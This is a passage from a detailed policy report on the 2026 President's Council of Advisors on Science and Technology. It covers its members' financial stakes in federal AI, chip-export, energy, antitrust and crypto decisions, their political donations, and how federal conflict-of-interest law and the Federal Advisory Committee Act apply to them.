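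Presidents who choose advisers to fit their priorities may still face problems outside them. Bush's council first met in December 2001, shortly after the anthrax mailings to politicians and journalists. MIT News reported that it set up a group on terrorism whose subjects included detectors for biological weapons and ways to sanitize contaminated mail. The first report from Obama's council, in August 2009, was about the H1N1 influenza outbreak. One of that council's co-chairs had helped lead the Human Genome Project, and another had run the National Institutes of Health. In a similar emergency, the present council would have to bring in outside experts, who usually join only after the council has decided what to study.

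The council's range of fields would be easier to restore than its earlier share of academics. A university biologist, a medical school physician, a climate scientist and an economist would fill four of the nine open seats. With Martinis, they would make 5 academics out of 17 members, or 29 percent, slightly below the share when Bush's council began.

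## What do the members' companies stand to gain from federal AI policy?

All 13 appointees have money in businesses that benefit when AI spending grows, according to R&D World. How much those businesses benefit depends partly on decisions by federal agencies, Congress and the courts. PCAST makes none of these decisions. Most of the ones that have helped members' companies came before March 2026, so the members' seats on the council can't have caused them. But many of the same questions are still open, and the council could advise on nearly all of them.

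| Federal decision | Position in early December 2026 | Members' companies most affected | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports to China | Nvidia may sell the H200 under license but has stopped shipping it; Congress may ban sales of newer chips | Nvidia, AMD | $2.4 billion of Nvidia sales in one quarter |
| Chip exports to the Gulf | Exporters need licenses again | Nvidia, AMD | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the United Arab Emirates |
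| Overriding state AI laws | Executive order in place, but no statute | Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | No good estimate |
| Data centers and power | Orders to speed up construction and new reactors | Oracle, Dell, Nvidia, AMD, Oklo, Commonwealth Fusion | $500 billion planned for Stargate; 1.2 gigawatts in Oklo's deal with Meta |
| Antitrust | By the end of 2025 Google had lost two cases and Meta had won one | Google, Meta | No good estimate |
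| Federal purchasing | Energy Department supercomputers announced in 2025 | Nvidia, Dell, Oracle | At least eight machines, prices mostly unknown |
| Crypto enforcement | Regulators dropped their case against Coinbase in 2025 | Coinbase, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz | No good estimate |
| Quantum research funding | Second on the administration's list of research priorities | Qolab, Google | No good estimate |

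### Chip exports to China

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, out of concern that they would help China build military AI. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped licensing such sales. It then reopened part of the market through two deals, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). In August 2025 it let Nvidia sell its H20 chip and AMD its MI308, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to certain Chinese customers, in return for 25 percent. The Revolving Door Project conflates the two deals and dates the H200 agreement to August.

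Jensen Huang described the bargaining in a closed-door House interview on 1 December 2026. According to the transcript, Trump first asked for 50 percent, Huang proposed 15, and Trump settled on 25, which Huang accepted. Huang's answer seems to cover both deals at once, so it isn't clear when Trump asked for 50 percent. Huang also said Nvidia had never before paid the government a share of its revenue.

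The government collects its share of H200 sales through a 25 percent tariff. It charges the tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips go through the United States first.

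Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, including nearly 580,000 H200s, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some of the approved buyers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Mast, a Republican, published the figures to criticize his own party's administration.

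Actual sales have been much smaller. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. If the 25 percent charge applied to the full value of these sales, the government's share was roughly $600 million.

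Even that income has stopped. Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips but did not explain why. The company's forecast of about $130 billion for the following quarter includes no revenue from data center processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia had already written down $400 million of excess H200 stock.

Much of the shortfall is due to Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has let in only small numbers of H200s. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. The $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts would come to only $4,000 for each of those chips, far below the price of an H200, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the estimate is too high.

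After months of lobbying, Huang got the permission he wanted in the H200 decision, but so far it has been worth little to a company of Nvidia's size. AMD's gain is harder to judge because the published license totals combine the two companies.

### The tightening of November 2026

Export policy then moved against the chipmakers. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in another country. Chinese companies had been able to train AI models this way without importing restricted chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which suggests the bureau did not fully control its own rule.

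The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It has two parts that matter most for the council's members:

- Exporters need a license for advanced chips going to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters also need a license to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Sales to qualifying American-owned customers there are exempt, although the exporter has to report them.

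Nvidia and AMD could lose foreign customers under both parts. Cloud companies such as Oracle and Google may lose Chinese clients under the first part, but the exemption in the second gives them an advantage over local competitors in places like Malaysia.

The rule came four days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). He had come under scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The same administration that restricted Nvidia's sales also helped Huang get his job back within a few weeks. Officials spent a weekend planning his return and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's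 effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*.

Congress may go further. In July, lawmakers put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them (Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The lobbying seems to have failed, since on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to keep the measures in the bill. One of them would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

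The ban would not cost Nvidia any current sales, because the administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. But it would prevent Trump from reversing that policy, as he did on the H200. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he might have to bargain with Congress. Nvidia benefits more from a president who can grant exceptions than from a fixed rule, at least while the company has access to him.

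### Chip exports to the Gulf

In May 2025 Trump announced that the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to the Revolving Door Project. Nvidia announced a deal with Saudi Arabia the same month, during Trump's visit to the region. The Emirati limit doesn't show how many chips were delivered, but it is nearly as large as the total number of H200s licensed for China. Unlike the Chinese government, the Emirati government wants the chips.

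According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also restores license requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Nvidia and AMD can still sell there, but only with approval from the Commerce Department, which can slow the sales or attach conditions.

### Overriding state AI laws

There is no broad federal law on AI, so states have written their own. Companies that build or finance AI models would mostly prefer a single, lighter national standard. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some funding from a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

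Google and Meta have a direct interest because they develop advanced models, and Andreessen Horowitz has one because it has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Nvidia's interest is less direct, since its sales depend on how much its customers build. Huang nevertheless urged lawmakers on 3 December 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI, and Trump signed the order the following week. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the decision, but the idea did not start with him, since Republicans in Congress had already tried to block state AI laws that summer.

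Nobody has a good estimate of what the companies would save. The cost of complying with a reporting law is probably trivial for Google and heavier for a startup in Andreessen's portfolio. Rules that could delay a model's release would matter more to both.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws. These include a March 2026 legislative proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and a July draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission argued that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

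Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating from AI regulation. The Justice Department and xAI sued over its 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on public notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Andreessen Horowitz has invested in xAI, so a council member's firm had a financial interest in the outcome. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the state might have rewritten the law anyway.

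The companies' prospects in Congress have worsened. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than Trump's executive actions and would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants the federal standard to be a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes her version more likely to prevail there. Developers would then have a national standard but still have to meet stricter state rules.

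### Data centers and the power to run them

Private companies pay for most AI data centers. The federal government affects these projects mainly through permits, land, reactor approvals and rules on imported equipment. Trump has issued executive orders to remove regulatory barriers to building data centers. At the start of his second term, he announced Stargate, a venture in which Oracle, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank plan to spend $500 billion.

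Oracle has the most at stake in Stargate. R&D World reported that Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue had grown by 84 percent and valued the company's partnership with OpenAI at more than $300 billion. Oracle may not receive all of that money. The companies dropped an expansion of one Texas data center after disagreeing over financing, and Oracle could lose money if OpenAI cannot pay for everything it has ordered. Faster permits would help Oracle build, but they would not remove that risk.

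Dell earns its money earlier in the process, when companies buy servers for a data center. The Revolving Door Project put Dell's AI server sales at $30 billion in fiscal year 2026. Dell began the next year with more than $43 billion in unfilled orders, according to R&D World, which exceeds its AI server sales for the entire previous year. A policy that speeds up data center construction would help Dell turn those orders into revenue sooner.

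The chipmakers gain from the same construction. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the October 2026 quarter, more than double that of a year earlier. AMD is much smaller, with a record $16.6 billion in data center revenue, according to R&D World's March figures. For Nvidia, then, domestic and allied demand matters far more than licensed sales to China, which attract most of the political attention.

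Electricity is a growing constraint, and two members' companies sell technology that could ease it. Jacob DeWitte's company, Oklo, develops small nuclear reactors and has a deal to supply Meta's data centers with 1.2 gigawatts of power, slightly more than a typical large reactor produces. Executives from both companies sit on the council. Both would benefit from quick federal approvals, because Oklo could start selling Meta the electricity sooner.

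DeWitte is also among the members most affected by policy. In May 2025, he was one of five people invited to stand beside Trump as the president signed an order to expand the use of advanced reactors for national security. Oklo's share price rose after the order and again that September, when the United States and Britain signed an agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Based on his household's stake in March 2026, each $10 change in the share price changes the family's wealth by about $215 million.

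Oklo also spent more than $2.4 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $520,000 in 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board before he took office, and his department plays a large role in federal nuclear policy and funds PCAST. These links put Oklo in an unusually good position to influence federal policy, but they do not show that Wright has favored the company.

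Bob Mumgaard's Commonwealth Fusion Systems benefits from the same demand for power, though over a longer period. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, and has not yet supplied commercial electricity. A few years of faster data center permits would do little for the company directly. It would gain more from federal research money, simple licensing rules and customers willing to sign contracts long before a plant is ready.

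### Antitrust and other decisions about ownership

Google faces several federal competition cases and Meta has faced regulatory proceedings, as Rock-Torcivia pointed out when the council was new. Trump's first administration brought the two best-known cases in 2020, when the Justice Department sued Google over internet search and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

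A judge ruled against Google in the search antitrust case in August 2024. In September 2025 he refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some search data with rivals and barred exclusive contracts for distributing its Gemini AI app. Google lost a separate antitrust case over advertising technology in April 2025, and Meta won its own in November 2025.

The courts decide these cases, but the administration decides what its lawyers ask for, whether they appeal and whether they settle. Google and Meta could gain a great deal from lenient choices. It would be odd for PCAST to advise on a particular lawsuit, but it could easily recommend a general approach to competition in AI, and the companies' lawyers might cite that recommendation.

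Other members have a stake in federal decisions about mergers and ownership. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, and competition regulators may want to examine the purchase. When the federal government forced a sale of TikTok's American business, Oracle and two investment firms took a combined 45 percent of the new company. By May 2026, Larry Ellison had personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of the financing for Paramount Skydance's attempt to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, a deal that needed the Justice Department's approval. The deal has little to do with AI, but Ellison could gain or lose more from it than from most of the AI decisions discussed here.

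### Federal purchasing

The government also buys AI equipment. In 2025 Dell and Nvidia won an Energy Department contract for a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California. The department had not released the price by May 2026. In October 2025 Huang announced that Nvidia would build seven more AI supercomputers for the department, the largest of them with Oracle. Oracle is also helping the Central Intelligence Agency, its first customer, use generative AI.

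These contracts are probably small next to the companies' private business. Nvidia took in about $1.3 billion a day in the October quarter, so even an expensive supercomputer would not change its results much. But government orders bring prestige, and scientists who learn to use one company's equipment are likely to want it again.

Government purchasing creates a more specific conflict of interest than most AI policy. If PCAST recommended that the government build more computing capacity for scientists, Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle would be obvious bidders, and all four have leaders on the council. The proposal might still be sensible, and many universities would welcome it.

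### Crypto enforcement

In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that it was dropping its case against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange it had accused of running an unregistered securities exchange. Two future council members had a direct interest in the outcome. Fred Ehrsam co-founded Coinbase, sits on its board and owns about 4 percent of it, according to the Revolving Door Project. Marc Andreessen is also on the board, and his firm was an early investor.

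The commission acted 13 months before Ehrsam or Andreessen joined PCAST. Trump had campaigned as a supporter of the crypto industry, and the decision fits his general policy. But both men had already gained from this administration's choices when they joined.

Paradigm, Ehrsam's investment firm, has a related interest in prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. In 2024 it filed a brief supporting the market Kalshi against the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which had banned some of Kalshi's election contracts. Kalshi won in the district court, and the Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in May 2025. Paradigm had not invested in Kalshi when it filed the brief but has since become a significant backer.

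### Quantum research funding

Federal money for quantum research could help John Martinis's company, Qolab, even though he would seem to have the least to gain of the members. Qolab could benefit directly through grants and contracts, or indirectly if the money trains specialists it needs to hire. There is no published figure for how much Qolab might receive.

Google also builds quantum computers, and Martinis once led that work. Both companies would benefit from a larger federal budget for the field. They might disagree about how to spend it, because Google can pay for its own laboratories, while a young company needs public money more.

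### Political giving

Several members and their companies have given money to Trump, the Republican Party or groups that campaign for their industries. The table lists the main gifts with known amounts. Rock-Torcivia reported the three companies' inauguration gifts, and the other figures come from the Revolving Door Project, a critic of the council. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

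| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC | $12.5 million | 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen | Fairshake, a pro-crypto super PAC | $11.9 million | 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen | Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC | $2.5 million | 2024 |
| Safra Catz | Preserve America, a pro-Trump super PAC | $1 million | 2024 |
| Google, Meta and Nvidia | Trump's inauguration | $1 million each | For January 2025 |
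| Fred Ehrsam | Trump's inauguration | $1 million | For January 2025 |
| Fred Ehrsam | Fairshake | $250,000 | Before the 2024 election |
| Sergey Brin | Republican National Committee | More than $400,000 | May 2025 |
| David Sacks (co-chair) | Trump 47 Committee | $400,000 | 2024 campaign |
| Jacob DeWitte | Republican National Committee | More than $50,000 | November 2025 |

Sacks hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that raised $12 million for Trump. Ellison has given tens of millions of dollars over the years to committees that support Republican candidates for Congress. Huang contributed to Trump's new White House ballroom. YAC News, a small outlet, put Nvidia's pledge at $25 million in *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026).

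In December 2025, Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, committed $6.25 billion to children's savings accounts in the federal "Trump Accounts" program. This was the largest gift that might please the president, though it was not a political donation.

None of this shows that anyone bought a seat. Sam Altman, who has no seat, gave as much to the inauguration as Ehrsam did. DeWitte had made small gifts to both parties before his larger one. Andreessen gave by far the most, but about 90 percent of his total went to the two industry groups, which spend on elections well beyond the presidency. Donors and appointees may also overlap because presidents like to appoint their supporters. The gifts are better evidence of what members want from the government, which in Andreessen's case is friendlier policy on AI and crypto.

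### Where the members' interests clash

The members' companies want different things from federal AI policy. Nvidia and AMD want to sell chips to as many countries as possible, while Google, Meta and Oracle buy chips in enormous numbers and might prefer that fewer go abroad when they are scarce. Nvidia received $60.1 billion from the largest data center operators in the October 2026 quarter, more than half of its data center revenue. Google also designs its own AI chips, so it is both a customer and a competitor of Nvidia.

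The members also have conflicting interests in antitrust policy. OpenAI could benefit if Google has to share its search data, and Andreessen's firm owns part of OpenAI while Oracle depends on it as a customer. Brin has the opposite interest. The power companies Oklo and Commonwealth Fusion may compete for the same federal support, and both want a good price for their electricity from companies looking for cheap power.

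Another possible dispute concerns open models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Nvidia has good reason to favor open models because they create customers for its chips outside the few biggest developers. The purchase of Hugging Face would also give it a stake in how people share them. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models, although it releases some smaller open ones. Andreessen's firm has invested in both Mistral, which is known for open models, and OpenAI, which is known mainly for closed ones.

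Because some members' companies compete, the council may find it hard to recommend a policy that helps one at the expense of another. Huang would probably meet resistance from AMD's Lisa Su if he asked for advice that favored Nvidia. The members have much less reason to disagree about faster permits, more electricity, larger federal computing budgets or lighter rules for AI developers. The people most likely to object to those policies are state officials, consumers and residents near new data centers, and none of these groups has a representative on the council.

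## Which ethics and openness rules apply to the members?

Two federal laws deal with advisers who could profit from their own advice. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, limits what individual government employees may work on. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) sets standards for a whole panel, including its balance and its openness to the public. Section 208 applies to the council's 13 outside members only if they count as government employees, and the White House does not appear to have said publicly whether they do.

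### Employees or representatives?

Experts on federal panels often serve as special government employees, a status for people who perform temporary duties, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*, they are federal employees and must follow the executive branch's ethics rules, although some of those rules are looser for them than for regular staff.

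A representative member instead speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a labor union. The government expects representatives to be partial, and section 208 doesn't cover them. If Jensen Huang represented the chipmakers, he could argue for looser export rules in a council meeting without breaking the conflict-of-interest law, but doing so as a special government employee might be a crime.

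Trump's order does not settle whether members are legally representatives or government employees. It calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government." The word "representatives" might have its legal meaning, or it might just mean people from business, universities and so on. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees federal ethics rules, has long advised agencies to look at what a member does rather than rely on such wording. The Federal Register text also allows travel expenses on the terms for people "serving intermittently in the government service," which is weak evidence that members are employees.

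Members of earlier PCASTs also appear to have served as special government employees. *Public advocates, private advisors* describes the science adviser as the council's "only federal employee," but Evans and Matthews probably mean the only member with a regular government job. A legal opinion in the Knight Institute's *Waiver of the Application of Conflict of Interest Laws* treated members of another presidential panel, the Commission on Strategic Forces, as special government employees who needed waivers to work on matters affecting their own finances. That opinion relied on a Defense Department determination, so it doesn't settle how the White House must treat PCAST.

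Agencies have sometimes used representative status where it did not fit. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some had appointed experts as representatives even though they wanted the experts' own judgment, and so had not reviewed them for conflicts of interest. This happened partly because the rules come from three sets of laws, on advisory committees, conflicts of interest and federal personnel. ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a study for the government's own body on administrative procedure, pointed out that Congress wrote none of these laws specifically for advisers' conflicts.

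The public also knows little about the members' ethics filings, because special government employees on advisory panels normally report their finances on a confidential form. Most of what is known about the members' wealth comes from company filings and the press. None of the 13 has a publicly known conflict-of-interest waiver. In spring 2026, NOTUS's *The White House Gave an Anti-Fraud Leader a Conflict-of-Interest Waiver* counted only five officials who had received one from the White House in Trump's second term, including David Sacks and Energy Secretary Chris Wright but no outside member of the council. However, the members had only recently joined, and the White House or another office could have issued waivers since.

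### What section 208 forbids

Section 208 bars a federal employee from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the employee's own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the council's lack of formal power does not exempt its members. The law also covers the financial interests of the employee's spouse and minor children, and of any organization the employee works for or helps run. Jacob DeWitte, for example, would have to consider the Oklo shares in his spouse's name as well as his own. A violation can bring up to one year in prison, or five if it is willful.

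The main limit on section 208 is that it covers only a "particular matter," meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them, such as an industry. A license, a contract or a lawsuit involves specific parties, while a regulation for one industry is a particular matter "of general applicability." A broad policy that affects a large and varied group, such as a national plan for science education, is not a particular matter, so section 208 lets employees work on it whatever they own.

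A special exemption, 5 CFR 2640.203(g), also lets advisory committee members work on a matter of general applicability when their only conflict comes from an outside job, as long as the matter would not have a "special or distinct effect" on them or their employer other than as part of a class. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) gives the example of a drug company chemist on a committee that recommends standards for AIDS vaccine trials. The chemist may take part even though the company is developing such a vaccine, because the standards would affect every developer.

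The exemption does not cover stock in the employer. In another of the regulation's examples, an engineer at a defense contractor advises the Pentagon on missiles and owns $20,000 of the contractor's shares. The engineer may not take part in committee matters affecting the company without a waiver or another exemption. Federal rules also exempt shareholdings of up to $15,000 for matters involving specific parties and $25,000 for most industry-wide ones, but company founders own far more than that.

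This makes the exemption much more useful to a salaried chief scientist than to the founders and chief executives on the current council. It might not help Marc Andreessen at all, because he is a partner in his firm and the exemption requires a true employer-employee relationship, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*. John Martinis could probably use it for his university job, but not for any shares he holds in Qolab.

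Members with a conflict can recuse themselves, sell the asset or ask for a waiver. A waiver under section 208(b)(1) is available to any federal employee whose interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the work. A waiver under section 208(b)(3) is only for special government employees on advisory committees, and the official who appoints the member must certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The second waiver suits people like Huang better, because their holdings are clearly substantial.

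### How the rules would apply to Jensen Huang

If Huang is a special government employee and the president asks the council for a general AI strategy, Huang could take part. Nvidia would benefit from almost any plan to build more data centers, but he could still participate because a national strategy also affects workers, universities, hospitals and most other companies. If one chapter recommended that federal laboratories buy a certain class of AI chip, however, that chapter would focus on the few companies that make such chips, and Huang would need to stay out of it.

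If the council considered a rule on exports of advanced chips, like the one the Commerce Department issued in November 2026, that would be a particular matter of general applicability. The exemption might cover Huang's job if the rule affected Nvidia only as one chipmaker among many, but Nvidia's size makes this doubtful. In one of the regulation's examples for a similar exemption, a research grant program is open to all, but only two or three universities could realistically win, so the effect on each counts as distinct. A rule on the most advanced AI chips might likewise have a distinct effect on Nvidia and on AMD.

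Huang's shares are a simpler problem because the exemption doesn't cover them. His fortune, most of it in Nvidia stock, is millions of times the engineer's $20,000. He would have to recuse himself or get a waiver. His brief resignation from his job in November 2026 would not have removed the conflict as long as he kept the stock.

If someone asked the council whether Nvidia should get a license to sell chips to one Chinese customer, the exemption for outside jobs would not apply, because the license involves a specific party. Huang could take part only with a waiver, which would be hard to justify when the council could get the same technical advice from someone without Nvidia shares. But PCAST rarely deals with individual licenses, so the export rule is the more realistic test.

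Section 208 restricts only what Huang does in an official capacity. As Nvidia's chief executive, he can still call the president and ask for the license. Other laws limit when a special government employee can represent a company before the government, but they mainly cover matters involving specific parties. The strictest reading of section 208 would therefore keep Huang out of a council discussion of the export rule but still let him lobby on it for Nvidia.

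If Huang were a representative instead, Section 208 would allow him to join all three discussions, and his colleagues would have to treat what he said as the view of his industry.

### What FACA requires

FACA requires a committee's points of view to be "fairly balanced" for the work it does. The committee's advice must also not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest." These standards are vague, and Evans and Matthews note that in practice the president has wide freedom to decide what balance means and can design a council to fit his agenda. OSTP must report on the council each year to the General Services Administration, including its plan for balanced membership. The present council has 12 members from business and one academic, and such a plan would have to explain how that membership is balanced.

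Trump's order leaves open whether FACA applies to PCAST. It gives the president's duties under the act to the energy secretary "insofar as" the act "may apply" to the council. Earlier presidents used similar wording, partly because of doubts about how far Congress can regulate the president's choice of advisers. Their councils followed the act in practice, and the Department of Energy's meeting notice *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) stated that PCAST operated under it.

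The notice also shows roughly how much public participation the act produces. It announced an online meeting for 11 July 2024 and set aside up to ten minutes for public comments, at two minutes each, enough for at most five people to use their full time. Anyone could submit up to ten pages in writing, and the council promised to publish the meeting's minutes within 45 days. FACA normally requires 15 days' notice, but the department published this one only nine days ahead, citing scheduling difficulties.

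The government can close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as national security. In 1990 White House lawyers concluded that the science adviser could close meetings as director of OSTP, even while chairing PCAST. George H. W. Bush's council then held 11 closed meetings of its full membership in three years. Over the next 16 years, under Clinton and George W. Bush, the council held only one such meeting. All 46 scheduled meetings of Obama's council included a closed session.

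Subcommittees are the largest gap, because FACA's openness rules generally do not apply to a subcommittee that reports to the full council. The main exception under federal regulations is a subcommittee that advises officials directly, or whose recommendations the full council will adopt without further discussion. Drafts and internal correspondence are also hard to obtain, because the government usually treats them as part of a decision it has not yet made and withholds them under the Freedom of Information Act.

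Evans and Matthews see an advantage in this privacy because it lets members argue more freely and depend less on the government. That argument is stronger for a council with varied members. If most of a working group comes from the industry it is studying, nobody may raise the obvious objections, and the main conclusions may be settled before the public sees the draft. An open vote at the end would not show who proposed a recommendation or what the group rejected.

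### How far courts enforce the act

Courts have been fairly willing to enforce the openness rules. In 1992 a group of publishers sued OSTP over PCAST's secrecy. The suit forced the release of the council's agendas and minutes, and led the council to publish all seven of its reports that December, a month before the first President Bush left office. Later suits have opened other panels' records, including those of the National Security Commission on AI.

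Balance is harder to enforce. In 1989 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a complaint that a committee on food safety had no consumer advocates. One judge found the committee balanced enough, another thought courts had no workable standard for deciding, and the third would have ruled for the consumer groups. The groups lost, and for decades the split gave judges a reason to avoid such cases.

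Two decisions from 2020 made these cases easier to bring. *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* concerned an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy that barred scientists with EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. The appeals court in Washington ruled that judges could review the policy and that the EPA had acted arbitrarily, because it had long considered its grants compatible with committee service and had not properly explained the change. The court required a reasoned explanation but did not prescribe a mix of members.

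The ruling in *NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr* went further. Attorney General William Barr had set up a commission on policing whose 18 members all came from law enforcement. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organization, objected that the commission had nobody from civil-rights groups, criminal defense or the communities that police serve. In October 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that the commission was not fairly balanced and had also broken FACA's rules on open meetings and public notice. He stopped its work until it complied. The next month he allowed the Justice Department to publish the commission's report if it carried a disclaimer about the violations.

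The case is the best precedent for a challenge to the current PCAST. A union could argue, much as the civil-rights group did, that a council meant to focus on American workers needs someone to speak for them. The order also calls for members with "diverse perspectives."

A challenger would still face serious obstacles. The council is slightly less uniform than Barr's commission, because it includes Martinis and its members come from several industries with competing interests. Barr also chose his commission's members, whereas Trump appointed PCAST's, and the Administrative Procedure Act, a common basis for challenging federal agencies, does not apply to the president. A plaintiff might instead sue OSTP or the Energy Department over their duties under FACA, but neither could appoint new members. Trump's order also disclaims any intent to create rights enforceable in court.

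Nobody appears to have sued over the 2026 council's makeup. The lawmakers' letter that Representative Foushee's office (2026) released in February came before the appointments and did not allege a breach of FACA. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which objected to the members' conflicts of interest in March, persuaded the federal appeals court in Boston in 2020 to let it challenge the same EPA policy under FACA's balance requirement. Even a successful suit might bring only a disclaimer on a finished report, which would embarrass the White House but not stop the president from following the advice.

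### David Sacks's investments and waivers

Co-chair David Sacks is the only person on the council whose ethics arrangements are partly public. When Trump chose him as adviser on AI and crypto in December 2024, Sacks was a general partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he had co-founded, and he kept that job. As a special government employee, he could keep taking pay from Craft for time he spent working for the government, which federal law generally forbids regular employees to do.

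Sacks and Craft first sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, as Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. At least $85 million of that was Sacks's own, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. He kept stakes in private crypto companies through Craft. These stakes are harder to sell, and the White House put them at less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets.

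On 5 March 2025, White House counsel David Warrington gave Sacks a waiver for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry," according to a memo The Lever obtained. The waiver let Sacks work on rules for the whole crypto industry, although the memo acknowledged that his work could affect the value of his investments. The memo used the "not so substantial" test, but 3.8 percent of a $500 million portfolio, for example, would be $19 million.

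Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, first questioned Sacks about his conflicts in a letter of 6 March 2025, and by May he had not replied. She then asked OGE whether it had supported the waiver. According to the memo, the White House had consulted OGE, as the law requires, but the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had fired OGE's director about a month before the waiver. Warren also complained that nobody could check the memo's figures, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public.

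Later in 2025, the White House gave Sacks a second waiver, covering AI. That November, a New York Times investigation of his disclosures found 708 investments in technology companies. At least 449 had ties to AI and at least 20 to crypto, according to the Revolving Door Project's summary. These counts don't measure how much the stakes were worth, and the AI count could include companies with little to gain from his work, since many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies. Still, it is hard to see how Sacks could have advised on AI policy without affecting some of his own investments.

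In *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the advocacy group Public Citizen called for Sacks to resign, arguing that his status had exempted him from important disclosure and anti-corruption laws. This is partly right. His status let him keep his job at Craft and avoid public disclosure, but section 208 still applied to him, which is why he needed waivers.

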